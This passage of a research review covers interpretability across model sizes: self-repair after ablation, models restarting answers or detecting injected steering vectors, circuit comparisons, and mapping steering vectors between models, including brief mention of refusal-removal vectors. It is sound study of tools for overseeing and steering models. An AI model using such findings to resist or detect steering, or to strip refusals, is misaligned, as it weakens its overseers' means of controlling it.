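| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 |

A negative loss means the model preferred the correct name more strongly after the damage than before. The three smaller models repaired all of the damage, while the three larger ones repaired less than half of it. Most of this drop occurred between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

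The larger models still have working backup heads, since freezing those heads in the 12-billion-parameter model raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. But they have less opposition to release, because negative heads held back the right name by about 25% of the final gap between the names in the smallest model and by 5% in the largest. The backup response is also spread more widely in the largest model, where it takes 34 heads to account for 90% of the positive response. Gupta and colleagues suggest that other heads may cancel part of this response, but haven't tested it.

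A second model family, OPT, showed the same trend when the team damaged its retrieval heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 41% in the 125-million-parameter model to 98% in the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

These results come from one task with templated sentences and one training run at each size. The 70% repair in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, measured by ablating whole layers on factual prompts, shows how much the figure depends on the task and the kind of damage. None of these studies tests a model larger than 12 billion parameters. Still, the best available comparison of sizes gives no reason to expect large models to compensate for ablation better than small ones.

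### Recovery while the model writes

Self-repair happens before the model produces a word. A model can also recover after writing a few sentences of nonsense, even though the steering vector is still present at every new token. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* measured this recovery, which it calls endogenous steering resistance, in Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

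The researchers gave each model 38 requests for explanations and steered it with a sparse-autoencoder feature unrelated to the request. They tuned the strength for each feature so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. Another language model split each response wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored every attempt. In one case, the researchers turned up a feature for body positions while Llama 3.3 70B was explaining how to calculate a probability. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, although the second still contained a stray reference to an optical law.

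When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of about 4,900 responses, and the new attempt was better in 3.8%. In each of the other four models, fewer than 1% of responses recovered. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so steering caused the restarts. Steering the 70B model with vectors built from Wikipedia text gave a similar rate of 3.6%, so the effect isn't specific to sparse autoencoders.

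The researchers warn that they can't separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training. Gemma 2 27B is more than three times the size of Llama 3.1 8B but also stayed below 1%, so size alone doesn't predict recovery. The comparison may also favour the 70B model, because the team steered it at layer 33 of 80 after finding clearer recoveries there than at layer 50, the layer its autoencoder was trained for. They counted only explicit restarts, so a model that drifted back to the question without comment would have scored zero.

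Two further experiments distinguished between detecting the drift and resisting the vector. In the first, the 70B model continued the opening 500 to 2,000 characters of derailed answers without steering. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In the matched comparison, the steered model restarted in 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, without the model detecting the vector in its activations.

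The second experiment tested why the model stays on topic after correcting itself, even though the steering vector is still applied. On-topic text makes further on-topic text more likely, so the experiment compared three kinds of steered text from 447 episodes. Unaided steered answers scored 8.7 for relevance, continuations of an on-topic passage as long as the model's corrected text scored 30.4, and the corrected text itself scored 54.5. Having recent on-topic text to continue therefore accounts for about half of the improvement.

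The other half could reflect resistance inside the model, or an explicit correction could be more useful for the model to read than a neutral passage. Selection may also contribute, because an episode counts as a recovery only if the second attempt was better, while the comparison passages had no such filter. Some evidence suggests that processes inside the model contribute to the restarts. Switching off 26 features linked to whether an answer fits its question cut the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features with similar activity didn't reduce it.

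Prompting and training can also make models restart more often. Telling the 70B model to stop and get back on track if its answer went off topic increased restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%, and recoveries to 14.8%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on invented examples of self-correction increased restarts too, but the share that helped stayed about the same.

The paper describes its findings as consistent with the weaker steering that Ali and colleagues saw in larger Llama 2 models. But this kind of recovery can't have caused that result, because the Llama 2 test scored a single answer letter, and the model had written no off-topic text to correct. It is also unclear how far the effect applies to ordinary steering. The team chose features unrelated to the question and excluded the more abstract ones, because models have trouble recognising those as out of place. A vector that makes an answer more cautious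 or flattering produces text that is less obviously wrong.

### Can models detect an injected vector?

Some models can report a steering vector before it has affected their text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models that a "thought" might have been injected into their activations, then added a concept's vector in some trials and nothing in others. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported it at the start of the answer, before the text contained any clue, so the reports must depend on the activations themselves.

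*Latent Introspection* (2026) repeated the finding in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and found signs of it in two larger models. The researchers steered the model only while it processed the first turn of the conversation, so they were no longer adding the vector when it answered. They also examined the scores the model gave to possible answers, which can reveal a weak signal that doesn't show in the sampled text. With nine possible concepts, these scores carried up to 1.66 of the 3.17 bits of information needed to identify the injected concept perfectly.

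Researchers disagree about what the models detect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cites Lederman and Mahowald's argument that models detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it, and often guess common words. According to the paper, detection can be accurate but might not require any representation of the model's own state. It might be enough for the model to be sensitive to an irregular activation and report it in words. The paper also cites a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms, but only after training for that purpose, which may have created the ability.

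For steering, the dispute matters less than whether detecting a vector weakens its effect. These experiments measured only what the models reported, so they don't show whether the models resisted the vector. The restarts in Llama 3.3 70B don't show this either, because off-topic text alone was enough to cause them.

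## Do circuits found in small models reappear in large ones?

Larger models often do a simple task by the same method as a small model of the same family, using the same kinds of attention head. But the individual heads don't match, and ablating the same kind of head can help one model and harm another. Most of the evidence for a shared method comes from models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In much larger models, researchers have explained only parts of a few behaviours.

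### The indirect-object circuit

These comparisons usually start with the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John. The right answer, Mary, is the indirect object of the second clause, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the model's output using path patching, a refinement of activation patching that replaces what one later component receives from an attention head without changing what the head sends to other components. They first looked for heads that directly change the scores of the two names, then for heads that change what those heads attend to, and so on. They sorted the 26 heads they found into seven types.

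| Type of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The word after the first "John" | Copies information about "John" to this position |
| Induction | The second "John" | Attends to the word after the first "John" and signals a repeat |
| Duplicate-token | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals a repeat |
| S-inhibition | The last word | Attends to the second "John" and turns the name movers away from that name |
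| Name mover | The last word | Attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | The last word | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its score |
| Backup name mover | The last word | Copies the right name if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass on both the name to avoid and its position in the sentence. When the team altered these two signals separately, changing the position had the larger effect. In a separate test of the name movers' output, the name they were given was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

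The whole model scores Mary 3.56 higher than John on average. When the team ablated every attention head outside the circuit, 87% of that gap remained. They left the MLP layers running, so the 87% doesn't mean that attention heads do the task alone. The model couldn't do the task with all the MLP layers after the first removed.

The account is much less reliable for predicting the effects of ablation. Removing all the name movers lowered the gap by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. The team also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the isolated circuit and the whole model differently. With the worst sets removed, the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. A circuit can therefore reproduce a model's answers well and still lead to wrong predictions about the effects of editing the model.

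It did better at predicting mistakes. A model that finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name should struggle if both names are repeated. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect.

Wang and colleagues also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up. A small set of heads again directly affected the names' scores, but not all of them attended to the names, so the larger model may use a more complicated method.

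### The same task across the Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made a more systematic comparison in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. They used the name task and three others: choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a date range with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject.

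The team automated the search for circuits with a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection in the model matters. For each task, they kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance, a threshold they set in advance. The method needs the same number of passes through a model of any size, but each pass takes more computation in a larger model, and the team left out the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models to save computing time.

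The automated search found the connections but not what they did, so the team worked out by hand how the 160-million-parameter model does the name task, then checked whether the same steps mattered in the larger models. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating all the components that could have influenced that step. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that set the final scores. Models up to 17 times larger therefore did the task in largely the same way, although they also used duplicate-token heads, which the 160-million-parameter model did not. The number of components in a circuit also tended to increase with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

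Individual heads were much less stable, even within one model. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one at about 30 billion, while the model continued to do the task. A list of the circuit's heads made at 10 billion tokens would have been outdated by 40 billion, although the model's size had not changed.

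Copy-suppression heads had the opposite effect in Pythia from the one they have in GPT-2 small, although they follow the same rule in both. In GPT-2 small, these heads are the negative name movers, which suppress the correct name after other heads have promoted it. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they suppress the wrong name, because both names are already likely by that point and the heads act more strongly on the name that occurred twice. Ablating them should therefore widen the gap between the names in GPT-2 small and narrow it in Pythia.

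The team's selection of heads may exaggerate this contrast. To test whether the method stayed the same, they kept only heads whose ablation hurt performance, which would exclude any copy-suppression head that reduces the model's preference for the correct name. Gupta and colleagues found such heads in Pythia, with a weaker effect in the larger models.

The Pythia models also share an architecture and training data, which makes similar circuits more likely. All four tasks are easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits may be less consistent on harder tasks, which have more possible solutions.

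### Multiple-choice answers in a 70-billion-parameter model

Some abilities exist only in large models, so there is no small circuit to compare them with. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how DeepMind's Chinchilla models do one such task, choosing the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. On the MMLU test, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. It scored 32% when the team instead compared the probabilities it assigned to the text of each answer, so it had a little of the knowledge but couldn't connect it to a letter. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time.

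The team examined how the large model gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it knows the answer. They calculated how much each attention head and MLP layer directly raised the score of the right letter. Of the model's 5,200 components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the total positive effect. Copying these components' activations from one question into a second question recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first. Techniques used on GPT-2 small therefore also worked on a model about 600 times as large.

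The most important heads resemble name movers. "Content gatherer" heads carry information from the text of the right answer to the last token. "Correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the matching letter and raise that letter's score. Both models therefore have heads that attend to the right token and copy it, although the team did not test whether Chinchilla's letter heads also complete sentences with names.

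They then tried to describe what the correct-letter heads respond to. Three dimensions, instead of the 128 each head normally uses, were enough to reproduce where these heads attend, and seemed to represent an item's place in a list. But with random letters in place of A, B, C and D, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With numbers, Chinchilla did the task poorly and these heads appeared not to contribute. The heads' role is therefore partly general and partly tied to the letters A to D.

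Lieberum and colleagues say the manual work was very labour-intensive and some of their results were noisy or contradictory. For example, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects when the team patched them. They had no satisfying explanation, but suspected that later layers might weaken scores that are too high.

### Attribution graphs in a production model

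Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs in 2025. These graphs trace a computation through features instead of whole heads and layers. Researchers first build a replacement model by swapping the MLP layers for a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the layers' output from a small number of active features. For a single prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word, and draw the result as a graph. They test the graph by changing features in the original model.

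The paper developed the method on an 18-layer model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size Anthropic hasn't published. The software developer Simon Willison notes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the companion paper found similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. The researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that understanding a graph took a few hours even for a short prompt.

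A graph describes one prompt in one model, so it can't be transferred unchanged to another model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) write that the method also leaves much of the attention mechanism unexplained. They add that the connections between features are too noisy to read across all prompts at once, so each prompt needs its own graph. The gap in explaining attention would matter for a name-completion circuit, because attention heads perform most of its distinctive operations.

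Comparing models is becoming easier. The software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) produces attribution graphs for popular open-weights models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

### Function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models

Function vectors and task vectors are a more direct test of whether an intervention transfers, because they turn a finding about circuits into a way to steer a model. Both rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, a model given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" can infer that it should write an antonym. The vectors are meant to make the model do the same task without the examples.

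To build a function vector, researchers rank attention heads by how well each head's average output on the task restores the right answer when the examples in the prompt are scrambled. They sum the average outputs of the best heads and add a multiple of this sum to the residual stream at one layer, as with any other steering vector. A task vector is simpler because it is just the whole residual stream at one layer, taken from the last token of a prompt with examples. Researchers use it to replace the activation at the same layer in a prompt without examples.

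The original studies used only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested the methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using 11 tasks such as antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. It compared each model's accuracy when steered with its accuracy when given five examples. The table gives the percentage of model-and-task combinations that reached each share of the five-example accuracy.

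| Share of five-example accuracy reached | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, tuned | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

Tuning more than doubled the share of combinations that reached 90%, which means many of the failures came from using the wrong strength or number of heads. This agrees with the evidence that a fixed steering coefficient is a poor basis for comparing models. But even with tuning, about a quarter of the combinations recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy. The tuned figures are optimistic because the team tried eight strengths, eight numbers of heads and every layer, and reported the best result. In a 32-layer model, that makes 2,048 settings tested on only 50 word pairs.

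Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters that Da Silva and colleagues tested them on, and results were steadier than in smaller models. Results with function vectors showed almost no pattern by model, although many models responded poorly when the task was to translate out of English. Further training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, improved average results with function vectors but worsened them with task vectors. None of the design choices the team compared, including depth, width and number of heads, explained the failures.

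The same paper shows that results from a single model family can be misleading. It also retested DoLa, a method meant to make models more truthful by favouring words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. On a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of Llama 1 7B, from the family its inventors used, from 26% to 32%. It left Llama 3 8B unchanged at 32% and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%.

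The results also weaken the idea that each task depends on only a few heads. Earlier work had found that ten heads gave nearly the full effect in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. In Mistral v0.3, which has 7 billion, the function vector for capital cities didn't work until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. The two models are about the same size, so this difference has little to do with scale.

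### Linking a circuit in one model to another

Researchers can try to translate between the two models' activations with a fitted map instead of searching for a circuit again. The most detailed evidence about how layers correspond comes from *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026). They fitted maps for 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and used them to transfer steering vectors and probes.

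Their maps roughly preserve the order of the layers, but each layer in one model corresponds to a band of several layers in the other. The match became worse when the team allowed only one source layer for each target layer. This is a problem for transferring a circuit head by head, because a single layer has no exact counterpart, let alone a single head. The maps also use only the last token of each prompt, whereas the indirect-object circuit moves information between several positions.

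Sudakov and colleagues cite one case in which activation maps transferred a circuit between models, Cristofano's *Universal refusal circuits across LLMs* (2026). Refusal is a favourable case because a single direction can control much of it. Transferring it may therefore be more like converting a steering vector than moving a network of specialised heads. Success with refusal would not show that a map could transfer the steps of the name task.

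Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained "weight-sparse" models, which have simple circuits, and linked them to ordinary models. They set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many parts as they could while keeping the model's error below a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text equally well.

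The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Keeping only the circuit preserved the model's performance on the task, and deleting it severely damaged that performance. The team explained three such circuits by hand, which took about one researcher-day each.

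Gao and colleagues connect a sparse model to a dense one by training the sparse model together with bridges between the two. The bridge before each attention and MLP layer has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back. Some forward passes start in one model and finish in the other, and their predictions are trained to match the dense model's. This pushes the sparse model to do computations similar to the dense model's at the same layers.

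The researchers can then choose a meaningful channel in the sparse circuit and calculate the change needed in its activation, for example from its value for double quotation marks to its value for single ones. The bridge converts that change into a vector, which they add to the dense model's activations. In their test, this sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit, meant to make the model treat a line of code as the start of a loop, worked less well.

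The dense model in these tests and the sparse models bridged to it all had only four layers. The experiments show that an edit can transfer from a sparse model to a dense one, but they don't test transfer from a small model to a large one. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to explain a whole frontier model this way. They suggest instead bridging to a large model on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal.

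One of their findings did carry over to dense models without a bridge. A sparse model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, which implied that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Very long lists did cause mistakes in the sparse model, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes.

### Why the same description can hide different responses to ablation

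Circuit studies usually test whether a set of components is enough to do a task, not whether other components could also do it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough, so ablating one changes nothing. If a small model has one copy of the circuit and a large model has two, a study could find the same circuit in both, but ablating one copy would stop only the small model from doing the task.

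The differences between real models are less extreme. The Pythia models use much the same method for the name task, but when Gupta and colleagues ablated the heads that retrieve the name, the smaller models repaired far more of the damage. The circuit search by Tigges and colleagues could not have revealed this difference, because it stopped once the circuit accounted for 80% of the performance and did not look for parts that become active only after an ablation.

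An edit can also affect other tasks that use the same components. For example, the name circuit includes induction heads, which researchers first identified as heads that continue repeated sequences of any kind. Even a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, according to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). Two models may therefore share a circuit for one task but use its components differently in other tasks, so the same edit could have different side effects in each model.

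Finally, a description of a circuit may hold only for the inputs that researchers used to find it. For example, ablating Chinchilla's correct-letter heads could seem to stop it from answering multiple-choice questions if the tests used only options labelled A to D. The ablation would probably have little effect on questions with numbered options, because those heads don't appear to contribute there.

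## Can a steering vector found in a small model be converted for a large one?

Researchers can usually convert a steering vector from a small model for use in a larger model of the same family. They have converted vectors from models with at most 9 billion parameters for use in models with up to 235 billion. Where they compared converted vectors with ones found directly in the larger model, neither kind was consistently better. But they still need access to the larger model's internals and have to search again for the right strength, and a converted vector keeps the faults it had in the small model.

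### Fitting a map between two models

A steering vector has 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. Padding the smaller vector with zeros isn't enough to convert it, because separately trained models use different coordinates. The tenth entry in one model has no particular relation to the tenth entry in the other.

To connect them, a researcher runs both models on the same text and records the residual stream of each at a chosen layer. If the models share a tokenizer, the text splits into the same tokens in both, and every token position supplies a matched pair of activations. The researcher then looks for the A and p that make this approximation as close as possible across all the pairs:

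h_target ≈ A·h_source + p

Here A is a matrix with one row for each entry of the target's stream and one column for each entry of the source's, and p is a fixed offset. A map of this form is affine, or linear if p is zero. For the two Gemma models, A has about 8.3 million entries, and Bello and colleagues fitted it on ten million tokens of general text. The same A can then convert any number of steering vectors.

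### Why a steering vector needs no offset

A steering vector is a difference between activations, and the offset cancels in a difference:

(A·h₁ + p) − (A·h₂ + p) = A·(h₁ − h₂)

Suppose the source has a width of two and the target a width of three, with

A = [[1, 0], [0, 2], [1, 1]] and p = (5, 5, 5)

Two source activations, (3, 1) and (2, 2), differ by v = (1, −1). The map sends them to (8, 7, 9) and (7, 9, 9), which differ by Av = (1, −2, 0), the correct steering vector for the target. Treating v as an activation and adding the offset gives (6, 3, 5) instead, which is perpendicular to the correct vector because their dot product is 6 − 6 + 0 = 0.

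In this example, the offset would also make the vectors for more and less of a behaviour push the target model in nearly the same direction. Converting −v in the same wrong way gives (4, 7, 5), which has a cosine of 0.88 with (6, 3, 5).

Bello and colleagues' published conversion formula includes the offset p. If their code followed the formula, their experiments probably understate how well conversion works, unless p happened to be small. Two later projects leave the offset out. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM* that a direction has no origin, and Vitenko (2026) notes in *VERS* that the offset cancels in a difference.

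### How much of the large model a linear map can reach

A linear map can only produce combinations of the columns of its matrix A, which has one column for each source dimension. In the example, all mapped vectors therefore lie in one plane of the target's three-dimensional space. If the target's native vector for some behaviour were (−2, −1, 2), which is perpendicular to that plane, every mapped vector would be perpendicular to it. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a linear map from it could reach at most a 768-dimensional subspace of Llama 3 70B's 8,192-dimensional space.

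PRISM's maps reach even fewer dimensions, at most 256 for the map from Llama 3.1 8B to the 70B version, because Bonás and colleagues first reduced each model's activations to the 256 directions along which they varied most. This step also discards part of the steering vector, keeping 59% of its squared length in Ministral 3 8B, 42% in Llama 3.1 8B and 24% in Qwen3.5 9B. The Qwen vector still had the largest effect of the three in its larger model, so a vector can lose most of its squared length and keep the part that produces the effect.

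Bello and colleagues instead fitted a map from the strengths of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B to the activations of the 9B model. In principle, this avoids the limit because the dictionary had 16,384 features, far more than either model has dimensions. They converted three features, for writing in capital letters, mentioning dogs and writing in French, and these steered the larger model better than vectors converted from the smaller model's activations.

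Neither approach can supply a concept that the small model never learned. The small model's width limits what a linear map can reach, and what the model has learned may limit it further.

### The linear representation transferability hypothesis

The method relies on the assumption that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map approximately relates the activations at some layer of one to those at some layer of the other. Bello and colleagues call this the linear representation transferability hypothesis.

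The argument starts from a universal set of features that the training data encourages every model to learn. Each model stores these features in its own space, which has fewer dimensions than the universal one. A map could then work in two steps, from the source model's activation back to the universal features, and from those features to the target model's activation. The derivation treats the result as exact, but this is true only if the small model kept everything that the large one uses, because the first step can't recover anything the small model discarded.

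Evidence that the 2B and 9B Gemma models share features comes from comparing two sparse autoencoders, one for each model, with 16,384 features in each. A linear function fitted to predict the 2B model's feature vectors from the 9B model's had an error of about 114, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. Random matrices of the same shape gave much larger errors.

That result is probably no better than chance. If each feature vector has length 1, as is usual for these dictionaries, the whole 2B dictionary has a length of √16,384, or 128. A regression with 3,584 inputs and 16,384 rows removes about 22% of the squared length even from pure noise, which would leave an error of 113. The random matrices probably had larger errors only because their entries were larger. Separately trained dictionaries also list their features in different orders, and the test assumed that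 the orders matched, so a chance result would be expected.

The steering tests are more relevant. Bello and colleagues used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about topics such as openness, narcissism and whether the model believes humans are watching it. For each question, they subtracted the model's score for the other answer from its score for the answer showing the behaviour. They steered the 9B model with its native vector and with the vector mapped from the 2B model, then correlated the two sets of results. The average correlation ranged from 0.73, for a preference for immediate rewards, to 0.98, for the belief that no human is watching.

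These correlations may overstate how well the conversion works. They compare scores across questions at a fixed steering strength, and a model prefers some answers much more strongly than others even without steering. Two vectors that did nothing would leave both sets of scores identical and produce a correlation of 1. The team didn't steer with a random vector, which would have shown how much of the correlation came from the questions. Experiments by several teams on removing refusals give more direct evidence that mapped vectors can change what a model writes.

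### Linear or nonlinear maps

In another early study, *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025), Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder to translate one model's activations into the other's. Bello and colleagues report that this team got mixed or negative results with affine maps, and that it fitted its maps on the same data it used to build the steering vectors. A map fitted that way may work only for the contrast it was fitted on, so its success is weaker evidence that the two models share a common structure.

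Later measurements suggest that nonlinearity adds little. Vitenko tried to predict the activations of larger Qwen3 models from those of the 1.7B model. An affine map explained 44% of the variation in the 8B model and 50% in the 30B model, and adding a nonlinear network raised these figures only to 47% and 51%. The earlier team may have had less success with affine maps because of its choice of data, since a matrix with millions of entries can fit a narrow dataset in many ways that fail on other data. This is a guess, because the studies also used different models and methods.

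Either kind of map leaves about half of the variation in the large model's activations unexplained. Steering can still work because the map needs to convert only one direction accurately, not the whole activation.

A nonlinear map is also less convenient, because the converted steering vector depends on the activation to which the original vector is added, so the researcher has to recompute it for each input. With an affine map, the researcher converts the vector once and can add the result to any activation.

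### Fitting a map from the vocabulary

Fitting a map doesn't require running either model on any text. At the top of a transformer, every token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and the token's score depends on the dot product of that vector with the final activation. If two models share a tokenizer, their output vectors can be paired by token. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map with no offset to a large random sample of these pairs, and used it to convert steering vectors from layers well below the top.

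The researchers expected a vector that points towards the output vectors of certain words to promote those words, even when added at an earlier layer, because an added vector stays in the residual stream. Some mapped vectors pointed towards suitable words. For example, a vector for short-sighted choices, taken from layer 14 of Llama 3 8B and mapped to the 3B model, was closest to words such as "simpler" and "immediate".

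Lee and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models for the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues had studied. In most cases, the probability of the behaviour changed with steering strength much as it did with the 8B model's own vector. Vectors for reducing toxic language also transferred among the four sizes of GPT-2, mostly with effects similar to those of each model's own vectors. The comparison didn't include random vectors, but a match across a range of steering strengths is less likely to arise by chance than a high correlation between questions.

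The method requires the vocabulary to be arranged similarly in both models. To check this, Lee and colleagues calculated the cosines between 20,000 tokens in each model and compared the results. The arrangements were similar across the sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 3, but not across those of Gemma 2. A map fitted on activations is therefore safer for Gemma 2.

### Matching the layers

Mapping between two models also requires choosing which layers to pair. The usual rule is to match relative depth, so a layer halfway up one model pairs with a layer halfway up the other. Sudakov and colleagues instead learn the pairing with a method called MATCHA.

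For each prompt, MATCHA calculates how much each source layer should contribute to each target layer, then averages the source layers using those weights. It converts the result to the target's space with one projection, shared by all the layers, and a small nonlinear network. The researchers trained it for each pair of models on about 1,000 conversations. The conversions were less accurate when the weights were the same for every prompt, so the correspondence between layers may depend on the input.

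To measure accuracy, they mapped an activation from a smaller model into a larger one and checked whether the closest real activation there came from the same prompt. It did in 81% of cases, compared with 69% when they matched layers by relative depth. The advantage was greatest between models from different families.

MATCHA is nonlinear, so to use a small model's vector in a large one, it maps the large model's activation into the small model's space, adds the vector there and maps the resulting change back. This worked better than fixed layer matching on average across all 42 ordered pairs of models, but that average includes transfers from larger models to smaller ones.

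Sudakov and colleagues reported small-to-large and large-to-small transfer separately only for probes that detect hallucinated answers. When they applied a small model's probe to a larger model, MATCHA scored 0.658 and relative-depth matching scored 0.654, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Learning which layers to match therefore brought almost no benefit in this direction. When they applied a large model's probe to a smaller model, MATCHA scored 0.693 and relative-depth matching scored 0.664.

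Other results suggest that steering doesn't need an exact layer match. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, Vitenko found that a mapped vector behaved similarly at layers 22 to 30 but was too weak at layer 18. Bello and colleagues used layer 20 in both Gemma models, which is about three quarters of the way up the smaller model but halfway up the larger. Bonás and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model, settling on one about four fifths of the way up Llama 3.1 8B and one almost at the top of the 70B version.

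### VERS: shorter reasoning in models of up to 235 billion parameters

The widest test across model sizes comes from VERS, which makes reasoning models recheck their work less often. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. They often recheck a step in a paragraph that opens with "Wait" or "But", and many of these checks change nothing.

Vitenko built a vector meant to reduce such doubts in Qwen3 1.7B, using a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds an activation from a description. Vitenko used a single solution to a competition problem, which contained 35 points where the model was about to doubt itself. At each point, Vitenko replaced the last paragraph of the activation's description, which predicted the doubt, with a prediction that the solution would continue. The vector is the average difference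 between the activations rebuilt from the edited descriptions and those rebuilt from the originals.

Vitenko then fitted an affine map to each of three larger Qwen3 models, using about 46,700 token positions per pair, and converted the vector. After the first 256 tokens of reasoning, the policy adds the converted vector at every paragraph break. The vector's length is a fixed multiple of the current activation's length, so the strength in VERS is the same quantity as the relative strength c.

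The table shows results on 400 questions from MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, and on 128 harder competition problems. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Qwen3 model | c | MATH: tokens saved | MATH: accuracy | Competitions: tokens saved | Competitions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.0 | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
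| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.5 | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The two largest models use only some of their parameters for each token, about 3 billion in the 30B model and 22 billion in the 235B model.

The savings on MATH vary little across model sizes, partly because of how the steering strength was tuned. For each larger model, Vitenko excluded strengths that lowered accuracy too much on development questions, then chose the one whose saving came closest to the small model's. The results therefore show that a suitable strength existed at every size, but not that the vector was equally powerful in every model. The small accuracy losses on MATH are also not very informative for the larger models, which answered 98 to 99% of these questions correctly without steering.

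Neither the map alone nor the disturbance of adding a long vector explains the shorter answers. When Vitenko sent random vectors through the same maps, the 8B and 30B models' answers became about 7% longer. The 235B model's answers became 3.5% longer, though Vitenko ran this control only on the development questions.

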